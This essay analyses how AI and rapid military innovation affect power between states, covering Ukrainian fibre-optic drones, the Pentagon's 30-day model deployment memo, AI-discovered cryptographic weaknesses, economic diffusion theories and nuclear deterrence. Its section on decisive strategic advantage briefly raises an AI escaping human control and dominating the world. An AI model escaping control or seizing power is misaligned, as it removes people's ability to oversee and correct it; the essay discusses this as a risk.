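Writers on the war often say that adaptation takes weeks. For example, Ferguson (2026) says in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that Ukrainian product cycles "are now measured in weeks". Molloy's interviews support this for changes that manufacturers make to their own drones. Long-range drones get major modifications every four to six weeks, FPV drones change faster, and one interviewee described weekly changes. But copying or defeating an enemy's invention can take much longer, as it did with fibre-optic drones.

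| Date | Fibre-optic drones in Ukraine |
|---|---|
| 2022 | A Ukrainian company builds one, but the cable is too expensive |
| 7 March 2024 | A Ukrainian radio expert documents a Russian one |
| Mid-March 2024 | Ukrainians copy it |
| August 2024 | Russia uses them in large numbers in Kursk |
| August 2025 | Ukrainian brigades have them, but Ukraine is still catching up |
| Early 2026 | Ukraine has no reliable way to locate or neutralise them |

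If the copying time ends with the first Ukrainian copy, it was one week. But DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) still described Ukraine as "racing to catch up" 17 months after the first sighting. The Ukrainians who made the first copy were not starting from nothing. The first date in the table comes from an interviewee who told Molloy that his company had built a fiber-optic drone two years before anyone documented a Russian one.

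The main obstacle was the fibre-optic cable. In 2022 a 500-metre spool cost $1,000, and at that price the cable for a 15-kilometre flight would have cost about $30,000. Both sides bought spools from China, and Ukraine built up its own fibre production from nothing only in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine picked up the idea almost at once but needed more than a year to make the weapon in large numbers.

Countering fibre-optic drones has taken longer still. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, reported in early 2026 that there was no reliable way to locate or stop them. Nets and shotguns help, but after almost two years nothing worked as well against these drones as jamming had against radio-controlled ones. Their usual range had reached 15 to 25 kilometres by January 2026, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres.

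Even the starting date is uncertain. *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) cites Russian sources who date the first combat use of one model to 13 August 2024, while RBC-Ukraine puts the first recorded cases in autumn 2024. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates their first use at scale to August 2024. These dates may all be right, since a first sighting, a model's first attack and large-scale use are different events. But counting from August instead of March makes Ukraine's response look five months quicker.

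Tactics can also become outdated within a year. In autumn 2025, Sweijs and colleagues heard that Russian teams of three or four soldiers were slipping between Ukrainian positions, sometimes by crawling through gas pipes. In 2026, the Kyiv Independent reported that Ukraine had learned to counter this and that Russian advances had largely stalled.

Older equipment sometimes stays useful in a different role. Tanks in Ukraine now stay well behind the front and mostly work as mobile artillery. Volunteers wrote software for ordinary tablets that calculates how a crew should aim at targets it can't see. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively* (2026) describes Western fighter jets and other modified aircraft shooting down drones. Sweijs and colleagues estimate that tanks, frigates and fighters still take at least 90% of European spending on developing and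 buying equipment. Some of that money may be well spent, but a tank is expensive if it can only be used as artillery.

### The arithmetic of an ageing advantage

The effect of ageing on a lead is easier to see with numbers. Suppose new work adds r points to a state's military advantage each year, while half of whatever advantage it already has disappears every h years. The time h is the half-life of the advantage. Then

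change in advantage per year = r − (ln 2 / h) × advantage

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The advantage settles where gains and losses are equal:

advantage = r × h / ln 2

The table assumes that Norland, the invented country from earlier, gains 10 points a year. The half-lives are illustrations, not measurements.

| Half-life | Share of today's advantage left after two years | Where the advantage settles |
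|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.4% | 4 points |
| 6 months | 6% | 7 points |
| 3 years | 63% | 43 points |
| 10 years | 87% | 144 points |

Norland can rely on past work for a long time if its capabilities have a half-life of ten years, but if the half-life is six months, the capabilities it had two years ago have lost almost all their value and its position depends on what it has done since.

A short half-life also makes it easier to overtake an established leader. Suppose Norland starts with 100 points' worth of advances that still work against Sarre and adds 20 a year, while Sarre starts with none and adds 30. If advances never became outdated, Sarre would need ten years to catch up. With a half-life of ten years it needs seven and a half, and with a half-life of six months it needs just under two. But a shorter half-life also limits the lead Sarre can build, which eventually reaches 144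 points with the ten-year half-life and only 7 with the six-month one.

Real advantages do not fade this smoothly. Fibre-optic drones stayed immune to jamming for two years, but Russia lost a communications link in a single day. On 1 February 2026 the American company SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service, so Ukraine did not have to invent a countermeasure. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit distant supply routes, and that Russia was looking for alternatives.

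The formula also adds advances together, but a weapon works only if all its essential parts do. If the radio link has a half-life of three months, a drone with a ten-year airframe becomes outdated almost as quickly as the link, unless its crew can replace the link. Equipment designed so that its radios, software and AI models are easy to replace can therefore stay useful much longer than any of those parts.

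### A new model within thirty days

The Pentagon has tried to get new models into use sooner. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered its AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases.

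Hegseth also listed what he thought was slowing the department down, including testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and the security approvals that software needs to run on military networks. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law, and told programme managers to buy systems whose parts other companies can replace. He argued that the risks of "not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where a model does not behave as its users intend.

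The order did not give the armed forces access to all the models at once. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the department announced agreements in May, about four months after the memo, with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Later models may arrive faster now that these agreements exist. The department has also changed its plans often. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) cites Defense One's Patrick Tucker, who observed that the strategy was the department's third of its kind in as little as four years.

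Delay matters mainly in comparison with a rival's delay:

lead in fielded AI = lead in models + rival's integration time − own integration time

If American models are six months ahead of China's and China's armed forces take three months to integrate a new one, US forces have an eight-month lead in the field if they integrate theirs in one month, but are three months behind if they take a year. Dotterrer similarly warns that the same capability is spreading to adversaries every week a model spends in testing.

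The half-life formula gives a rough way to compare the benefits of testing with the advantage lost while testing. With a half-life of six months, a model loses about 11% of its advantage in one month and 29% in three. If an untested system has an 80% chance of working, a month of testing is worth the delay when it raises that chance to 90%. Three months of testing would not be worth the delay even if it made the system perfectly reliable.

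That calculation supports Hegseth only if a failed system is useless but harmless. If it could hit the wrong target or leak secret plans, longer tests may be worth the delay. A chatbot for paperwork needs much less testing than software that recommends targets, so a single 30-day deadline is probably too long for some uses and too short for others.

The deadline requires delivery within 30 days of a model's public release, but it doesn't cover the skill needed to use the model. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces would depend mainly on how well they assimilate it. A unit that gets a new model every few months may never learn the weaknesses of any of them. Foreign developers can also start studying each model on the day it is released.

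### A discovery that weakens many systems at once

A mathematical discovery can weaken every system that relies on the same mathematics, whereas jamming one type of drone leaves other types unaffected. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed, so the protection lost value only because somebody learned about them.

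The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption that should resist quantum computers. Three days earlier, three US government cybersecurity bodies (ONCD, NSA, and CISA) had confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries affected some cryptography in current use, but they also saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

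Nobody has shown that the weaknesses allow practical attacks. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly to newer algorithms.

The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Better encryption can protect future messages, but not those that adversaries have already intercepted.

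Replacing encryption can be slow even when the replacement exists. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. According to Matishak and Martin, the deadlines for the most important US government systems are 2030 and 2031, and agencies have until 2035 to finish. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 for the whole federal transition.

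From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Removing a weakness could therefore take years, even if it took only a few months to find.

Two laboratories made such discoveries separately, which suggests that other developers could do the same once they have similar models. The companies themselves warned that American laboratories are not the only developers. If only one laboratory had made such a discovery, the United States might have hoped to keep the knowledge to itself for a long time. The evidence would be stronger if one of the laboratories were Chinese. Both are American and have models of similar ability, and they did not say whether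 they had found the same weaknesses.

Chinese laboratories' public models are four to eight months behind American ones. If the gap in codebreaking is the same, Chinese laboratories might find similar weaknesses at about the time Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their encryption, and years before governments finish replacing theirs. They could need longer, since the American discoveries came from unreleased models. This estimate also doesn't account for what foreign intelligence agencies may already know.

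The replacements could become outdated too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes using the company's Mythos Preview model to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature scheme. In early December, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of the new American standards. The research did not produce a practical attack, but Otto reports that it left the company "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run.

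The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), saw the timing as an advantage because organisations were already replacing their old algorithms, and AI could test the new ones before everyone depended on them. This is a good reason to look for weaknesses early, but it is less reassuring for owners of equipment that can only ever run one algorithm.

### Who gains when technology ages quickly

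Fast obsolescence helps latecomers by making an established leader's past work worth less. By April 2026 the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah was adopting fibre-optic drones, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026). Hezbollah could learn that the idea worked without going through years of jamming and failed designs. The weapon was two years old by then but could still be effective against an army that had not adapted to it.

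Latecomers that catch up still have to keep updating their equipment. A drone that works in spring may need a new radio by summer, and someone has to design, make and deliver it. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. In 2025 more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones, by Molloy's figures, and their engineers heard directly from soldiers about what had stopped working. Another country could copy one of these drones much more easily than it could build a similar industry.

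Ferguson argues that AI favours major powers over smaller ones, because huge drone forces will need data centres and advanced models to control them. He also thinks AI helps flexible innovators and hurts armed forces attached to old equipment, among which he counts the US military. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to make 300,000 drones by 2027. Ukraine made 15 times that number of FPV drones in 2025 alone.

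In Ukraine the technical lead has changed hands. Russia was ahead in fibre-optic drones for at least a year, and its Rubicon unit was good at spreading new methods to the rest of the army. Engelsberg Ideas' *Ukraine is mastering 21st-century warfare* argues that Ukraine has since been adapting faster, and counts 196 Russian electronic warfare systems that Ukraine struck between June 2025 and March 2026. Neither side's inventions gave it a lasting advantage, as we would expect if these capabilities become outdated quickly.

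The ability to innovate quickly becomes outdated much more slowly than the inventions it produces. Factories, trained engineers and good communication with the front stay useful through many generations of drones, as British shipyards did through several generations of battleships. A latecomer can therefore catch up with a leader that has stopped improving, but it will struggle to catch one that is organised to keep improving.

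A lead can therefore build on itself even when capabilities become outdated quickly. If Norland's capabilities have a half-life of six months but its yearly gains double every year, its advantage eventually doubles every year too, even though almost nothing from two years earlier is still useful. This could happen if AI sped up the design of weapons and countermeasures as much as it has sped up programming, and if Norland kept most of the benefit. Ukraine's experience so far gives little reason to expect this. Drone makers there work very fast, but they still have to wait for cable, factories and soldiers' reports from the front.

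## When a technical lead becomes power over other states

A country can stay ahead in AI for years without gaining any influence over its rivals. To gain influence, it has to use the technology to become richer or strengthen its armed forces before rivals catch up. Getting richer would probably take longer than building military strength, which could happen much more quickly, but a rival with nuclear weapons is hard to coerce.

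### Leading industries or wide adoption

Pruet and colleagues note that long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One traditional explanation is that power goes to the state that dominates a new leading industry, such as cotton textiles in the late 18th century or chemicals in the late 19th. While the industry is young, that state has a near-monopoly and can spend the profits on more research or a bigger navy.

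Jeffrey Ding's rival theory, set out in a 2024 book, is that power goes to the state that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, even if another state invented it (reviewed in Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). He argues that a few brilliant inventors matter less than many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to their own industries.

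Using a technology widely can raise a country's output more than leading in one new industry. Suppose a new industry makes up 5% of Norland's economy and a breakthrough doubles the industry's productivity, which raises Norland's output by about 5%. Sarre has no such industry, but it uses the technology to make workers 10% more productive across four fifths of its economy, which raises its output by 8%.

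Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution fits both theories. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how Britain pulled away from France and Prussia by industrialising first, used the returns to expand its empire, and gained a lead that took others decades to close. Britain dominated the new textile industry. It also had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers, and associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so machinery and factories spread quickly. Because Britain had both advantages, we can't tell from its rise which mattered more.

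The second industrial revolution is a better test, because different countries led in different ways. Germany had the star chemists and dominated the chemical industry, so the traditional theory suggests it should have replaced Britain as the economic leader, but the United States did. Ding credits machine tools, which cut and shape metal, and the American practice of making interchangeable parts. Manufacturers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars could all use these methods. American companies also applied basic chemical processes across many industries.

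Ding finds the same pattern in the 1980s, when Japan dominated consumer electronics but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy. Japan is a weaker test than Germany, though, because it had about half as many people as the United States. To match America's total output, each Japanese person would have had to produce about twice as much as each American. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could match America's total output by producing about a quarter as much per person.

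Ding's theory is also narrower than the book's title suggests. He told a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was asking how technology, if it drove Britain's rise, enabled the country to lead in productivity. He was not trying to explain everything about why Britain became a great power.

Productivity is only one source of power, and a small industry can give a state leverage if other states cannot do without its products. Advanced chips make up a small part of the American economy, yet the United States can slow Chinese AI developers by refusing to sell them these chips. Ding could therefore be right about growth even if the traditional theory better explains which states can put pressure on others.

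### What the two theories predict for AI

The table sets out what each theory implies.

| | Power goes to the leader of a new industry | Power goes to the widest user |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's rise | Britain dominated textiles | Machinery spread through the British economy |
| Britain's successor | Should have been Germany, which led in chemicals | The United States, which made the widest use of machine tools |
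| Signs of who will gain from AI | The best models and chips, and the profits from selling them | Companies that use AI well, and workers who can adapt it |
| Value of a seven-month lead in models | Large, if it locks in customers | Small, if adoption takes decades |
| Countries that build no frontier models | Fall behind | Can do well |

If AI took 30 years to spread through an economy, a seven-month lead in models would be only 2% of that time. A country that adopted AI a few years faster than its rivals could easily make up for starting with worse models.

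Ding concluded in 2024 that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. American computer scientists and AI specialists were more likely to work across the economy, while China trailed in software engineering skills and in its companies' use of new computing technology. Those who focus on leading industries pay more attention to China's rapid growth in research spending, scientific papers and patents.

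By some measures, however, the traditional theory favours the United States too. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. If the United States stays ahead, that would fit both theories. Countries such as Japan and South Korea would provide a better test. Segal notes that such countries hope using AI throughout their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. If they gain as much from AI as the United States does, Ding's theory will look much stronger.

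Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, finds Ding's history persuasive but doubts that it helps with decisions about the future. Nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and if their effects take decades, the politicians who could have influenced them will have left office long before. Drezner also thinks the theory ignores politics. Wide adoption of a technology creates losers, who may resist it.

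Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two other reviewers, ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. I think this is the most important question about Ding's theory.

Companies may adopt AI faster than factories adopted electric motors, because AI agents may be able to do some of the redesign themselves, such as rewriting a company's software and showing its staff how to use it. Adoption might then take years instead of decades, and a lead of a few months would matter more. The same agents could also help companies in countries that are behind, as long as those companies could buy or copy them.

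### How fast organisations can change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor had already called AI a "normal" technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be small.

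In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. Halving the testing time without using AI would reduce the total to eight years, and a country that did both would need only 4.4.

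Kapoor and colleagues stress that such bottlenecks can change, and want researchers to look for ways to speed up testing. A state with slightly worse AI could therefore gain more from it than a state with better AI, by reforming its hospitals, companies and armed forces sooner.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. The automated pipeline described earlier did get a paper accepted, but only at a workshop, and that test used a different system and different standards. If the gap persists, AI could help a state much more with breaking codes, where it can check its answers, than with deciding which weapons to buy.

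Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million AI chips, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. Yet AI had not changed the foundations of national power. They suggested that either it was not good enough or nobody had found the right way to use it. Factory owners had a similar problem with electricity. At first they replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor, and only later rearranged their factories to take advantage of smaller motors.

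Governments face a further obstacle because private companies own the leading models. Segal puts American private investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even though its model Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. Segal thinks the Chinese government's firmer control over its technology companies gives China a competitive advantage.

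A country's total computing power may therefore be a poor guide to what its government can use in a crisis. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a government would need to redirect that computing power to national purposes. A country with many privately owned data centres might have less computing power available in the first week of a war than a rival with fewer data centres but closer links between them and its armed forces.

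### A century of submarine research in ten years

Civilian technology has often given states military power indirectly. The marine chronometer, an accurate clock for use at sea, let merchant ships work out their longitude, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The Haber-Bosch process, developed in Germany to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, reduced the country's need for imported saltpetre to make explosives. *Engines of power* argues that general-purpose technologies have deeper military effects than individual weapons do, but those effects usually take a long time to appear.

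AI could shorten that time by speeding up military research. In the submarine example from Pruet and colleagues, research on undersea sensing becomes ten times as fast in 2030. By 2040, it would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130, decades after the last Columbia-class submarine would have retired.

The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on submarines that enemies cannot find. Even if a surprise attack destroyed every missile on land, these countries could still retaliate from their submarines.

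One way to find a submarine is to detect how its metal hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors can measure very small distortions, but they work only when extremely cold. AI is starting to help researchers look for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which would make the sensors more practical at sea. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when Pruet and colleagues wrote. AI may also help pick out a submarine's signal from background noise and combine readings from several kinds of sensor.

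Even a large scientific advance might not be enough to detect submarines at long range. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor has to be a thousand times as sensitive to work at ten times the range. Beyond some point, natural changes in the magnetic field hide the submarine however good the sensor is.

A navy would also have to put the sensors in the right places. If a submarine could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, covering that area would take over three million sensors with a range of one kilometre. If the breakthrough extended their range to ten kilometres, about 32,000 would be enough, but the navy would still have to build them, lay them across an ocean and keep them working.

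The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and experts disagree about how realistic it is. Microsoft's chief executive has set a similar goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Pruet and colleagues quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could even slow science down. Researchers may keep a wrong theory for longer if AI makes good predictions from it.

### What a seven-month lead is worth

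The same reasoning applies to any kind of military research. At normal research speed, a state seven months ahead of its rival has done seven months more work. If AI makes research ten times as fast on both sides and the rival stays seven months behind, the leader has done the equivalent of 70 months more work at the normal speed, or about six years.

But a six-year lead in science does not necessarily give a state sole possession of a weapon for six years. Suppose a weapon takes 70 months of research at normal speed, or seven months with AI, and the follower starts seven months after the leader. The table counts months from when the leader starts.

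| Case | Leader fields the weapon | Follower responds | Leader's time without a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal research, five years to build | Month 130 | Month 137 | 7 months |
| Fast research, five years to build | Month 67 | Month 74 | 7 months |
| Fast research, but the follower builds the weapon in four and a half years | Month 67 | Month 68 | 1 month |
| Fast research, but the follower builds a countermeasure in two years | Month 67 | Month 38 | None |
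| Fast research, and software that takes one month to field | Month 8 | Month 15 | 7 months |
| Only the leader ever gets fast research, five years to build | Month 67 | Month 137 | 70 months |

The leader gets its six years only if the follower never gets comparable AI. Otherwise it gets at most seven months, after five years of building. In the meantime, the follower can build the same weapon faster or find a way to defeat it. A state therefore has to compare building times as well as research times to judge whether a lead in AI will be useful.

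Slow building causes another problem when research is fast. During the five years it takes to build the weapon, research advances by as much as it normally would in 50. The leader must either build designs that will soon be outdated or wait for better ones and field nothing new in the meantime. Shipyards and factories that can switch designs quickly would become more valuable.

Software is the main exception. A leader could field new tools for hacking, planning or analysing intelligence within weeks, and for the next seven months those tools could be the equivalent of six years ahead of its rival's. Seven months might be long enough to win a short war, if the leader's forces knew how to use the tools. Biddle found, in studying the Gulf War, that better technology helps most when the people using it are also more skilled.

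### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

Some people expect AI to overcome all these delays and give one state a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense of a lead big enough for "complete world domination". Their argument has six premises:

1. AI takes over AI research, and progress speeds up sharply.
2. Rivals cannot catch up, so a lead of months grows into a huge gap in capability.
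3. The leader's AI invents far better weapons and defences.
4. The leader builds enough of them before its rivals can respond.
5. It can then disarm its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons, at a cost it is willing to accept.
6. It keeps control of its own AI throughout.

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a lead of months could be decisive, mainly because a fast enough intelligence explosion could open a gap in that time between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Amadori and colleagues collect the military consequences that he and others expect, including superhuman hacking, vast swarms of drones, new weapons of mass destruction, and automated factories that mass-produce them.

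His military timetable is slower. He wrote that armed forces without superintelligence would become "hopelessly outclassed" within "a matter of years". A rival that got similar AI seven months later would still have most of those years to respond. His argument therefore depends on the AI gap continuing to grow, or on the leader using its early advantage to stop the rival from catching up.

The leader might not have to fight. Aschenbrenner suggested that once it was clear the United States would win, it could offer China and others a deal. They would accept limits on AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. To agree, rivals would have to believe that they had lost and that the United States would keep its promise.

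### Why a slightly better AI may not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that although very advanced AI might let a state dominate countries that have today's AI, its actual rivals will have improved theirs too. In their example, AI develops through numbered levels, and a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29.

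The levels are imaginary, but they show how fast progress would have to be. If each level took two months, a state seven months ahead would lead by three or four levels. To lead by 15, it would have to reach a new level about every two weeks. A lead of a few months could be decisive only if AI advanced much faster than it had by late 2026.

A small lead might also matter more in some kinds of competition than in others. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning. Suppose an attractive move turns out to be a trap eight steps later. A side that can plan nine steps ahead can set the trap, and an opponent that can plan only seven will fall into it, so a small difference in planning ability decides the outcome. But armies rarely know exactly how an opponent will respond, so a plan that works in a simulation may fail in a war.

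Weapons production is another obstacle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on Ding and Dafoe's view that general-purpose technologies rarely bring quick military dominance, and point out that a state needs its most important weapons, such as drones, in large numbers. Robots have improved more slowly than AI models, so a state might be able to design a superb drone long before it could make ten million of them. Automated factories could eventually remove this limit, but people would have to build them first.

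Rivals may also be able to steal the leader's AI. Stealing a model might keep a rival much closer to the leader. One framework for protecting AI models has five security levels, the highest of which could keep out the best-resourced state attackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. States that feared falling behind might also resort to sabotage or attack.

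Finally, an intelligence explosion could make the leader less able to control its own AI, because the speed that helps it get ahead of its rivals also leaves it less time to test its systems. An AI that escaped human control might dominate the world, but no state would then have a decisive strategic advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of these objections is conclusive. AI could help companies secure their models, for instance, or let the leader find ways to disable rival systems without building many weapons. Their case is strongest when the follower stays close behind. If only one state had highly advanced AI for several years, it would have time to build weapons, and the comparison between levels 30 and 29 would no longer apply.

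### Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack by a more technologically advanced rival as long as the rival believes that some of the state's weapons would probably get through. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could give a state an advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". In his view, better sensors would find the other side's weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles.

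The leader's attack and defences would have to be almost perfect. Suppose Sarre has 400 nuclear warheads. Norland's surprise attack destroys 95% of them, and its defences stop 90% of the 20 that are left. On average, two warheads still reach Norland, and the chance that none does is only about 12%. Norland would need defences that stop 99.5% of the surviving warheads to have a 90% chance that none reaches it.

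This calculation assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently. But one unexpected decoy or software fault could let many warheads through at once. Norland also could not test the whole plan beforehand, because a realistic test would require Sarre to launch its missiles.

Deterrence would fail only if several things changed together. Norland would have to find Sarre's submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same time, and track them until its weapons arrived. It would have to stop nearly everything that survived, including weapons delivered by cruise missile, ship or truck. Its leaders would also have to be confident enough in all of this to risk their own cities. Cyberattacks on Sarre's communications could help, but Sarre could give its submarine crews standing orders to retaliate if they lost contact.

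While Norland built its sensors and interceptors, Sarre could build more warheads, add decoys, move its launchers more often or keep its submarines closer to home. If Sarre had 2,000 warheads instead of 400, an average of ten would survive the same attack and get past the same defences.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Better intelligence could reveal where nuclear weapons are. Fast autonomous weapons could destroy nuclear weapons or the systems that command them, or do so much conventional damage that the victim considers responding with nuclear weapons. AI that helps commanders make decisions could leave them less time to notice mistakes or calm a crisis.

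Only some of these changes would give the leader more power. Norland could threaten Sarre more effectively if AI reveals where Sarre's submarines are, but if AI makes both sides decide too quickly, nuclear war becomes more likely and neither side gains. Even if Norland couldn't find the submarines, Sarre might believe it could and keep its missiles ready to launch at the first warning, which would put both countries in more danger.

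Nuclear weapons also protect a state's survival much better than its other interests, as the United States found during its atomic monopoly. Sarre's warheads would probably deter an invasion, but few would believe it would risk its own destruction over a strait. Even if Norland could never disarm Sarre, it could use better sensors, drones and software to take control of the strait, or use its wealth to win over Sarre's allies.

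## How other states respond to a widening gap

A state that is falling behind can act before its rival is strong enough to coerce it. It can go to war, sabotage the rival's research, negotiate limits, or look for allies and other suppliers. Some of these responses could do more damage than anything the leader meant to do with its lead.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

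Fearon argues that a declining state may start a war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Even if Russia had never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and German and Austrian leaders thought this might break up Austria-Hungary. Such a war can start even if neither side is greedy, both agree exactly on how power is shifting, and both want to avoid fighting.

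Norland and Sarre, the two invented states that both want the same strait, show how this works. Suppose Norland's AI will make it stronger next year, after which the balance between them stays the same. Controlling the whole strait is worth 1 to Sarre each year, and whoever wins a war keeps the strait for good. Four numbers then decide what Sarre does:

- p is Sarre's chance of winning a war this year.
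- D is how much that chance falls by next year.
- d is the weight Sarre gives to next year compared with this year.
- c is the cost of war to Sarre, in years of control of the strait.

If d is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% as much as the same benefit now, and having the strait for ever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10. Fighting now is therefore worth

p/(1 − d) − c

If Sarre waits, the most Norland can offer this year is the whole strait. From next year, Norland will leave Sarre just enough to stop it from fighting, which is whatever a war would then be worth to Sarre. Waiting is therefore worth at most

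1 + d × [(p − D)/(1 − d) − c]

Sarre prefers war now if fighting is worth more than waiting, which simplifies to

d × D/(1 − d) > (1 − p) + (1 − d) × c

This is Fearon's condition with the terms rearranged. The left side is what Sarre loses in all later years because of its decline. The right side is the extra share of the strait that Norland can offer this year, plus what Sarre saves by putting off the cost of a war for a year.

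With d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 1, Sarre prefers war if D is above about 0.07. A fall in its chance of winning from 50% to 43% would be enough, even though it is as likely to lose the war as to win it.

The threshold is low partly because war is unusually final in the model. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard argument doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. This objection matters a lot for AI because Sarre could bomb Norland's data centres, but Norland's engineers would still know how to build the models, so Sarre might face the same decline again a few years later.

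The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell (2006) shows that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. Sarre prefers war if its chance of winning will fall by 30 points in one year. If the chance falls by 3 points a year for ten years instead, Norland can make up for each year's decline with concessions, so Sarre has no reason to fight.

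An intelligence explosion could squeeze ten years of decline into one. But D measures the chance of winning a war, and a better AI model doesn't change that chance until armed forces can use it. If Norland needs five years to build the weapons its AI has designed, power shifts more slowly than the technology gap widens, leaving states more time to bargain.

### What nuclear weapons change

A higher cost of war raises the threshold, but only up to a point. The table keeps d at 0.9 and p at 0.5.

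| Cost of war to Sarre (years of control of the strait) | Fall in Sarre's chance of winning that makes war preferable |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 5.6 points |
| 1 | More than 6.7 points |
| 2 | More than 7.8 points |
| 3 | More than 8.9 points |
| 4 or more | No fall is large enough |

If a war would cost 20, two nuclear states should never fight over the strait. The whole strait is worth only 10 to Sarre, so Sarre would give it up rather than fight. The formula still gives a threshold of about 28 points, but that figure is misleading because the formula assumes that Norland always has to leave Sarre something to prevent a war.

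Sarre and Norland might fight over something more valuable than the strait. If Sarre expects Norland to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Sarre stands to lose its independence too. A war as bad for Sarre as losing the strait for 20 years might be only as bad as losing its independence for two, and then a fall of about 8 points would again be enough.

But a nuclear war could destroy the independence it was meant to protect. In Powell's version of the model, war destroys a fraction f of what the two sides are fighting over, and a patient state fights if D is above f/(1 − f). If war destroys 10% of the stake, a fall of just over 11 points is enough. If it destroys a quarter, the fall has to be more than 33 points. If it destroys a third or more, a state that starts with an even chance never fights, because its chance can fall by only 50 points.

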